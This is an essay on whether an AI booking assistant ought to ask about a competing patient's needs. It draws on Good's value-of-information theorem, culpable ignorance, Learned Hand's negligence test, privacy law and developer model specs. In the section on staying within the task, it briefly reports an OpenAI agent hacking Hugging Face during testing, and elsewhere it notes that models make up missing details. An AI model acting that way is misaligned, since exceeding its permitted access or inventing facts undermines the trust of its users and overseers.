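The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do by finding something out before choosing. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) that this value is never negative when the information is free. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone who already has a probability for a claim should bother to make new observations.

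The proof compares two ways of averaging. An agent that chooses now works out each option's average benefit over all the answers it might have received, and takes the option with the highest average. An agent that asks first takes the best option for whichever answer it gets. If *P*(*e*) is the probability of answer *e*, and *U*(*a*, *e*) is the benefit of option *a* when the answer is *e*, then

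max over *a* of Σ *P*(*e*) × *U*(*a*, *e*) ≤ Σ *P*(*e*) × max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *e*)

The left side is the expected value of choosing now, and the right side is the expected value of asking first. An agent that asks can always stick with its original choice, so it can't expect to do worse, and it gains whenever an answer makes it switch. If the same option is best whatever the answer, the two sides are equal and asking has no value.

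The theorem assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusions from the answer and that asking doesn't itself change anything. For example, an assistant that treated every cough as an emergency might do better not to ask.

### A one in ten chance of an emergency

In the model of the nurse's hour, the woman could expect 26.98 units of benefit. Suppose the man is probably less ill than she is but might be much more ill. There is a 10 percent chance that his need is urgent, with a mean benefit *m* of 80, and otherwise his *m* is 15. The assistant's *r* for him is still 0.2, which adds 2.33 units in either case. He can therefore expect 82.33 units if his need is urgent and 17.33 if it isn't, or 23.83 on average. Without further information, the nurse should go to the woman.

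If the assistant can find out which case holds, the answer will be "not urgent" nine times out of ten, and the nurse will still go to the woman. The tenth time, the nurse will go to the man and do 55.35 units more good than by going to the woman. The average benefit rises from 26.98 to 32.51, so the answer is worth about 5.5 units. The assistant should ask if the good lost by asking is less than that.

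The answer's value depends on how likely the emergency is. At 1 percent it is about 0.55 units. It peaks at 8.2 units when the chance is about 15 percent, because without the answer the assistant would then have no reason to favor either patient. Above that, the assistant sends the nurse to the man unless it learns that he can wait, so asking can benefit the woman. At 50 percent the answer is worth 4.8 units.

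If the assistant asks, the woman loses the nurse one time in ten, which leaves her worse off by 2.7 units on average, while the man gains 8.2. An assistant that cared only about her would accept some loss to avoid finding out. If it counted her interests double, asking would still produce a net gain of 2.8 units. So someone who gives loyalty as the reason for favoring her may have some excuse for not asking, but the argument from knowledge provides none, because it assumes that everyone's good counts equally.

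People often avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang let participants choose between $6 and $5 for themselves. When participants could see that taking the $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, about three quarters gave up the extra dollar. In another version, the other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and participants could learn which by clicking a button, at no cost. Nearly half didn't click, and most of those took the $6. If they had cared about the other person as much as the first group seemed to, Good's theorem implies that they could only have gained, in expectation, by looking.

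### Blame for not knowing

*Culpable Ignorance* (Holly Smith, 1983) discusses a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. The latest issue of his medical journal would have warned him, but he hadn't read it. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act", one that leaves a person in a worse position to know what he is doing. She asks whether he is to blame for the baby's blindness or only for neglecting the journal. It is hard to blame him for the blindness, because he was trying to help the baby. But if we blame him only for not reading, he is no more blameworthy than a colleague who skipped the same issue and never treated a premature baby, which many people also find hard to accept.

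The assistant's failure to ask would be a benighting act, but the harm would follow within seconds. A closer parallel is a doctor who fails to read the journal open on his desk as the nurses bring in the baby.

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman argue that a person is to blame for acting in ignorance only if her ignorance traces back to something she did while knowing it was wrong, such as deciding not to check when she knew she should. This view would excuse most careless people, and perhaps every assistant. But a developer still has to decide what an assistant should do, and can do so without settling whom to blame. The developer may also be the one who causes the ignorance, by training an assistant never to ask about anyone but its user.

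W. K. Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), described a shipowner who suspects that his ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. An assistant would make the same mistake if, to make its task easier, it concluded that the other patient doesn't much want the slot.

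The duty to inquire could be derivative, in which case it is only as strong as the value of information and lapses when no likely answer would change the decision. Or the agent could owe it to the person affected, who would then have a claim to a hearing whatever he is likely to say. A court, for example, has to hear a defendant even if the judge is sure of the verdict, and we would think the defendant wronged if it didn't. This second view seems right when someone may lose his home, but excessive for a clinic appointment.

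### The barge with nobody on board

In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor while a tug was shifting the lines, ran into a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. The man in charge of her had been ashore for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether her owner was partly at fault, and in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave a test that American lawyers still use. If *P* is the probability that the barge will break away, *L* is the loss if she does, and *B* is the burden of taking adequate precautions, then the owner is negligent if

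*B* < *P* × *L*

Keeping someone aboard during working hours was a small burden in a crowded harbor, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

In the nurse's case, the same test gives the same answer as the value of information. *P* is 0.1 and the man's loss is 82.33, so *P* × *L* is 8.23. The burden is the trouble of asking plus the 2.70 units that the woman loses on average. Asking is worthwhile if the trouble amounts to less than about 5.5 units.

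But Hand was judging damage caused by carelessness, and the law doesn't usually treat losing a race for a vacant appointment as an injury. American law also generally doesn't require people to rescue strangers. The man probably couldn't sue over losing the Thursday slot to the woman's assistant. Hand's test fits better if the assistant sees two bookings on Thursday morning, assumes one is a duplicate of the woman's, and asks the clinic to cancel it. If that booking was the man's, a few seconds of checking would have prevented a real loss.

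### What asking costs

Asking would take very little of the assistant's own time or its user's money. The assistant is already talking to the receptionist, so one more question takes perhaps ten seconds. If it had to call back, a three-minute call would cost the user thirty cents, assuming a voice agent costs ten cents a minute.

The delay may matter more. Suppose finding out uses up part of the nurse's hour and the benefit shrinks in proportion. The assistant could then spend about ten minutes on the question before the lost time outweighed the value of the answer. If the clinic can only reach the man tomorrow and the nurse is free now, the assistant shouldn't wait.

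Inquiry also takes up other people's time. If forty assistants a day each ask the receptionist to check with another patient, and each check takes three minutes, she loses two hours. AI has made asking questions much easier, but answering them takes as long as before. The congestion that Hadfield and Koh expect when agents can search at no cost would also arise from questions asked out of consideration for others.

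The assistant could save everyone time by asking its user once, in advance, whether it may give way to someone with an urgent need. The clinic could also routinely assess how urgent each patient's need is, so that no assistant has to ask.

There is little evidence on whether agents ask when they should. *Learning to Ask* (2024) reports that when an instruction lacked a detail they needed, models then tended to make one up. OpenAI has since published tests of how well its models follow its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants them to behave. Its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. But the tests cover only text conversations, not yet agents that act, so they don't show whether an agent would ask before taking something that someone else wanted. A model also has one less reason to ask about a stranger's needs than about a missing detail in its user's instructions, since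 it can finish the task without knowing anything about the stranger.

### People who want to be left alone

The receptionist shouldn't answer the obvious question, "What is wrong with him?" American health privacy law generally bars a clinic from telling a caller about another patient's complaint without that patient's authorization. The European Union's data protection regulation lets a company use health information only on narrow grounds, such as explicit consent. It exempts what people do for purely personal purposes, so it usually doesn't apply to a woman who looks up her neighbor from home. The companies that supply the tools she uses are not exempt, and a company that gets information about someone from another source normally has to tell that person.

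Developers also set limits. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* reports that Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November 2026, forbids using Claude to track people without their consent but still allows journalism and legal research.

Even a legal search can be unwelcome. Suppose the assistant learns the man's name and searches the web for his benefit, without asking him. It finds a post in which his sister mentions his chemotherapy, which is a good reason to let him have the slot. But he may have told his sister in confidence, and he might rather wait a week than have a stranger's software read about his cancer.

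The assistant can avoid this by asking for a decision instead of information. It could tell the receptionist, "If someone needs this appointment more urgently, please give it to them and find us another." She can then act on what she knows about the man without repeating it. The man can also decline to explain himself, and the assistant should be slow to treat his silence as a sign that he is well, since people with embarrassing complaints have more reason to keep quiet.

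### Unreliable answers and endless questions

The man's answer may be false. Suppose patients with urgent needs always say so, but one in five of the others falsely claims an emergency. Asking him is then worth 3.8 units instead of 5.5. If half of the others do, it is worth 1.2 units. If more than about 64 percent do, the man's expected benefit is lower than the woman's even when he claims an emergency. The assistant would then choose her whatever he said, so it shouldn't waste his time by asking. A nurse's assessment would restore most of the value, but is harder to get.

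The assistant also has to stop asking at some point. If the man's need turns out not to be urgent, he can expect 17.33 units. Further questions about which kind of help would suit him might double the assistant's *r* for him to 0.4, but this would raise his expected benefit only to 19.65, still far below the woman's 26.98, so the answers would almost never change the choice. One question about urgency gets nearly all the benefit here. This is a good reason for the assistant to ask it habitually rather than work out each time whether to ask, since that calculation also takes effort.

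The assistant could also ask about more people, but somebody in the city almost certainly needs a nurse more than either patient does, and an agent that had to find that person before acting would never book anything. A sensible limit is to inquire only about people whose claims the action would displace, such as the other patient, who has asked for Thursday.

### Staying within the task

The woman asked for an appointment, and she may be annoyed to learn that her assistant spent the morning investigating another patient. An agent with a strong drive to investigate may also look where it shouldn't, such as in the clinic's records system. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* cites an OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing as an example of how advanced models can break rules while pursuing a goal.

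OpenAI wants agents to stay within agreed limits. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Model Spec in which an agent proposes a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before arranging a business trip to London. The agent must then stay within those limits, even if exceeding them would serve the user. The same principle would presumably stop it from exceeding them to serve a stranger.

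Anthropic reaches a similar result by holding Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own judgment than for what it is told to do. It considers a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions. Booking the slot would follow the woman's instructions, whereas looking into the man's life would be the assistant's own idea. Searching the web for his name raises this concern, though asking the receptionist a question hardly does.

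### What developers want for people other than the user

The current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI reorganized it around five values. Under these values, models should be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change is meant to help models use good judgment where their instructions run out. According to Clubic, the intent of the people who direct the model comes first, but the value of care extends to those its work affects. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and says harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

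The guidance on non-principals in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude mainly covers people taking part in a conversation. The other patient isn't, so his clearest protection is in the rules on harm, which also cover people outside the conversation. If a user's wishes conflict with a third party's wellbeing, Claude should try to do what is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". When weighing a possible harm, Claude should consider how likely, severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are.

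An assistant can't estimate most of these for the man without finding out something about him. But the constitution's advice on asking is about what the principal wants. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and Anthropic considers it a fault to check in more than a simple task requires. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) similarly told the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the *user's* goals and to ask about those. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

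The new Model Spec may have weakened the stranger's protection against side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores como un humano* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that it used to be at root level, which users can't override. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. The woman could perhaps now tell ChatGPT not to worry about inconveniencing other patients. On the other hand, a new root-level rule requires the model to treat side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation, so an agent couldn't excuse itself by guessing that nobody was really waiting for Thursday.

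Both companies protect third parties' privacy. Anthropic lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude must weigh. In one of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic also reports, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking. ChatGPT uses this information for Leo's benefit by writing an invitation to ramen and mini-golf for his birthday, without mentioning that he stopped drinking.

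Both also forbid lying to outsiders on the user's behalf. Claude should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. In a Model Spec example, a user wants ChatGPT to do whatever it takes to get a $150 airline fee waived. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers, but ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family.

thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that no one would dispute, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The clinic is a harder case, because the woman's request is honest and the harm to the man is only possible. OpenAI does want models to consider how a user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, and to raise these without deciding for her. So before confirming, the assistant could tell the woman that someone else has asked for Thursday and offer to check whether he needs it more.

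If she says to just take it, the outcome may depend on whether a harm counts as foreseeable when one question would have revealed it. Negligence law often treats people as knowing what a reasonable person would have found out. CNA adds that, according to OpenAI, its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, so at the clinic ChatGPT may not do what the Spec calls for.

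## What happens when favor follows knowledge

The woman at the clinic is both her assistant's user and the person it knows best, so "favor your user" and "favor those whose needs you know best" give the same result in her case. The argument from knowledge supports only the second rule, and the two rules give different results when the assistant knows someone else's needs better than its user's.

### Newcomers, colleagues and people who switch memory off

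Suppose a small firm shares one assistant, which has kept notes on Daniel for two years and on Priya since Monday. The firm pays a technician for one hour a day, and the assistant decides whom she helps and with which of five tasks. Daniel and Priya need help equally, with a mean benefit of 20 units per task. With the earlier figures, *s* is 10, and the assistant's *r* is 0.6 for Daniel and 0.145 for Priya, about whom it has only basic facts. The expected benefit is then 26.98 units if the technician helps Daniel and 21.69 if she helps Priya, so Priya gets the technician only on days when her mean is at least 5.3 units higher than his. Meanwhile, the assistant keeps learning about Daniel but learns very little about Priya.

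Few firms would accept this, since Priya has the same claim to the technician as Daniel. A defender of the principle could ask the assistant to take a longer view. Suppose Priya's mean is 24 on her worse days, which are half of the total, and 16 on the rest. The assistant always chooses Daniel, because Priya can expect only 25.69 even on her worse days. If it knew her as well as it knows him, she could expect 30.98 on those days, and the average benefit over all days would rise from 26.98 to 28.98. If the assistant had to spend ten of her worse days getting to know her, it would lose about 13 units of benefit and make that up in about a week. An assistant that aims to do the most good therefore has a reason to favor the newcomer for a while. But this change only helps people the assistant will deal with again, and the other patient at the clinic probably isn't one of them.

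An assistant that reads its user's mail may learn more about other people than about its user. Suppose a woman writes short, practical messages, while a colleague sends her long ones about his divorce and his debts. Only one of them can take the last week of August off, and she asks her assistant to request it. The assistant has a much better idea of what a free week would do for him, so if favor follows knowledge, it should favor him. Hardly anyone would install such an assistant. She gave it access to her mail so that it could help her, and he was confiding in her, not asking her software for help. A salesman could also easily exploit the rule by writing to her at length about his troubles.

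The colleague's troubles still matter, and the assistant could remind its principal of them before it sends the request. A defender could also say that knowledge gives a reason to favor someone only if the assistant gathered it to help that person. This condition excludes the colleague only because of whom the assistant was working for when it read the mail, which is a fact about its role.

An AI system can gather a lot of information about a person who has told it nothing. Naidu (2025) reports in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user.

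Suppose the woman switches memory off because she is uncomfortable with how much her assistant has on file. Under the principle, she becomes a stranger with no better claim on its help than the man has. (Her provider may still have the information. OpenAI, for example, keeps past chats when a user turns memory off.) It is reasonable to expect her to accept worse help in some ways, since the assistant won't remember when she can drive. But she hasn't agreed that it should stop working for her, any more than a patient who asks her doctor to leave something out of her records has agreed to move down the waiting list.

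A defender might reply that she can tell the assistant what it needs to know when she asks for the appointment. But the man could explain his needs just as quickly if someone asked him.

### Who would gain

If every assistant did more for the people it knew more about, people who disclosed a lot would do better than people who disclosed little. How much better depends on what assistants can do with the information. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models without knowing which was which. People preferred a model trained on their own earlier ratings to a generic model and to one given a written description of them. But a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well, so someone who had disclosed nothing would have lost little. The study tested conversations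 with fairly small models, though, and a task like booking an appointment depends more on particular facts, such as the woman's tablets.

Disclosure may make the help worse for some people. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models' emotional reasoning about imaginary people, which shouldn't depend on who is asking. It found that adding a memory of the user changed the models' answers in ways that favored privileged users over disadvantaged ones.

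People also differ in how much they want an assistant to know. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users, mostly students in their twenties. The users liked not having to repeat themselves, and one imagined an assistant "like someone who knows you". But they worried about profiling and leaks, and some held information back or disguised it. Several mistakenly thought that memory lasted for only one conversation or that their chats were used to train the model. If an assistant's care for people depended on how much they disclosed, these mistakes would affect how much care they received.

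Users of AI companions often like it when the companion knows them. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), they associated being remembered with care, as long as the reminder suited the moment and they had some control over it. Several people interviewed for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much. People who use AI for work can feel differently. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026) quotes a software developer who was happy for ChatGPT to remember a project but not personal information, because "I want it to feel like a machine". Kirk and colleagues studied a larger and more varied group, who preferred systems that ask for their preferences to systems that infer them from chats or personal profiles.

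Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 51 percent of American adults never use chatbots, and so tell them nothing, based on a survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the same survey by age and income. Sixty-six percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those aged 65 or over, as do 66 percent of people with higher incomes and 41 percent of those with lower incomes. If a patient in her thirties or forties and another over 65 wanted the same appointment, there would be a 47 percent chance that only the younger one used a chatbot and a 9 percent chance that only the older one did. Older and poorer people tend to be in worse health, so if care went to the patients chatbots had data on, it would often go to those who needed it less.

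Some people avoid chatbots by choice. Among the non-users, 83 percent cited lack of interest and 79 percent cited concern about how companies would use their personal information. But 55 percent said they didn't know how to use a chatbot, and it would be hard to justify to them that they get less help because they disclosed less.

### A respectable reason to collect more data

If knowing a user better gave an assistant a stronger reason to favor her, a company could say it was collecting more of her data for her sake. Companies already have commercial reasons to collect such data. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize the content and ads they see, though it would not use some topics, such as trade union membership, for ads. Users can't opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize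 ads* (Nusca, 2025).

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. By August it had also launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads she has responded to. If she has personalized ads turned on, ChatGPT's memories can also affect which ads she sees, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a version in which OpenAI asks users to opt in before it draws on earlier conversations.

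OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks, and that it doesn't place ads near conversations about health. If so, the ads wouldn't make the woman's assistant serve her any worse. But remembering more about her can help the company choose ads she will click on, so it has a reason to remember more than her errands require. Lange compares a developer with such a conflict of interest to a trustee who invests a client's money in a venture from which she herself profits. The trustee has broken her duty even if the investment does well. By the same reasoning, the company can't justify keeping a longer file just by showing that it sometimes helps the user.

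Companies may also overestimate how much a longer file on a user helps if they test their memory features only with AI models that judge answers automatically. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that such models chose answers that used stored memories about a person substantially more often than the person did.

Developers could weaken this incentive to collect information by giving all users the same priority, regardless of what they have disclosed. They would still have a reason to collect what a task requires, but they could no longer justify collecting more by saying that it gives the user a stronger claim to help.

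### People with no one to speak for them

Goodin allows a state to press the claims of its own citizens because he presumes that everyone else has a state to do the same for them. If everyone has a protector, each can argue for its own people alone and everybody will still be looked after. He says the same about lawyers, who may press a client's case as hard as they can, but only if everyone has legal representation.

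Some people have no protector, or have one that is unwilling or unable to help. Goodin compares a refugee to a hospital patient who is acutely ill but, because of a clerical error, isn't on any doctor's list. All the hospital's doctors are responsible for him. In the same way, a refugee is the "residual responsibility" of all states together, though no particular state has to take him in. A state may give him a home, but it shouldn't press its own citizens' claims strongly at his expense. States that want to put their own citizens first must make sure everyone has a competent protector, just as bathers who don't want to have to rescue anyone must appoint a lifeguard. Goodin thinks states are so far from achieving this that they are often wrong to give their own citizens priority.

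On this view, the woman's assistant may argue for her alone if someone can argue for the other patient. He may not need an AI agent for that, since most adults can phone a clinic themselves, and he may have a daughter who will do it for him. But Goodin requires a *competent* protector, and competence depends partly on what tools other people have. If assistants check the clinic's calendar every minute and take cancelled appointments within seconds, a man who phones after work will rarely get one, however well he explains his needs.

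Giving everyone an assistant would help, and OpenAI has a reasonable argument for ads, which it says pay for wider access. But Goodin also thinks protectors need enough resources to do their job, and that someone should reallocate resources if they don't have them. The market for assistants doesn't do this. Free ChatGPT users who want no ads have to accept fewer messages and lose some tools, while people who can afford a higher plan avoid both the ads and the reduced limits. Many people also don't want an assistant, and they shouldn't need one to see a doctor. Only 5 percent of non-users told Pew Research Center that they were extremely or very likely to use a chatbot in the next year.

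If all assistants share the responsibility for people without one, each may leave it to the others. Goodin sees a similar danger when a community assigns a duty to some people. Onlookers may stand by while a lifeguard botches a rescue, so he wants others to have back-up duties. The clinic is the obvious candidate for such a duty, since it could keep some early appointments for people who phone. Where it doesn't, the woman's assistant usually can't tell whether the other patient has anyone to help him. It can still ask for Thursday, but it shouldn't press hard for her on the assumption that someone else is doing the same for him.

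### Deciding whom to help and how

The strongest defense of the argument from knowledge limits it to how the assistant helps, and leaves the assistant's role to determine whom it works for. The woman's assistant therefore keeps working for her even if she switches memory off or her colleague writes longer emails. In the shared firm, Daniel and Priya have equal claims, and the assistant uses its notes to choose a task for whichever of them gets the technician.

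This gives the right result in every case above, but it means that knowledge isn't what justifies favoring the user, so the defender needs another justification for the role. Goodin's works only if other people have protectors too. A defender who appeals instead to the woman's right to appoint an agent has to explain why her choice should count against a man who had no part in it.

The two decisions are also hard to separate when there isn't enough for everyone. An assistant that knows the woman can't come in the afternoon will insist on a morning appointment, while one that knows nothing about her might accept Friday at three. The first assistant's knowledge about how to help her then affects whether the man gets Thursday morning. Sometimes this is fair, because she can't come at another time, but he may have the same difficulty without her assistant knowing.

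A defender can answer that the records should also help the assistant find the option that inconveniences other people least. If the records show that the woman's shifts leave her free on Friday mornings, the assistant can ask for Friday at eleven and leave Thursday to the man. An assistant with no records might have insisted on Thursday because it didn't know what else would suit her.
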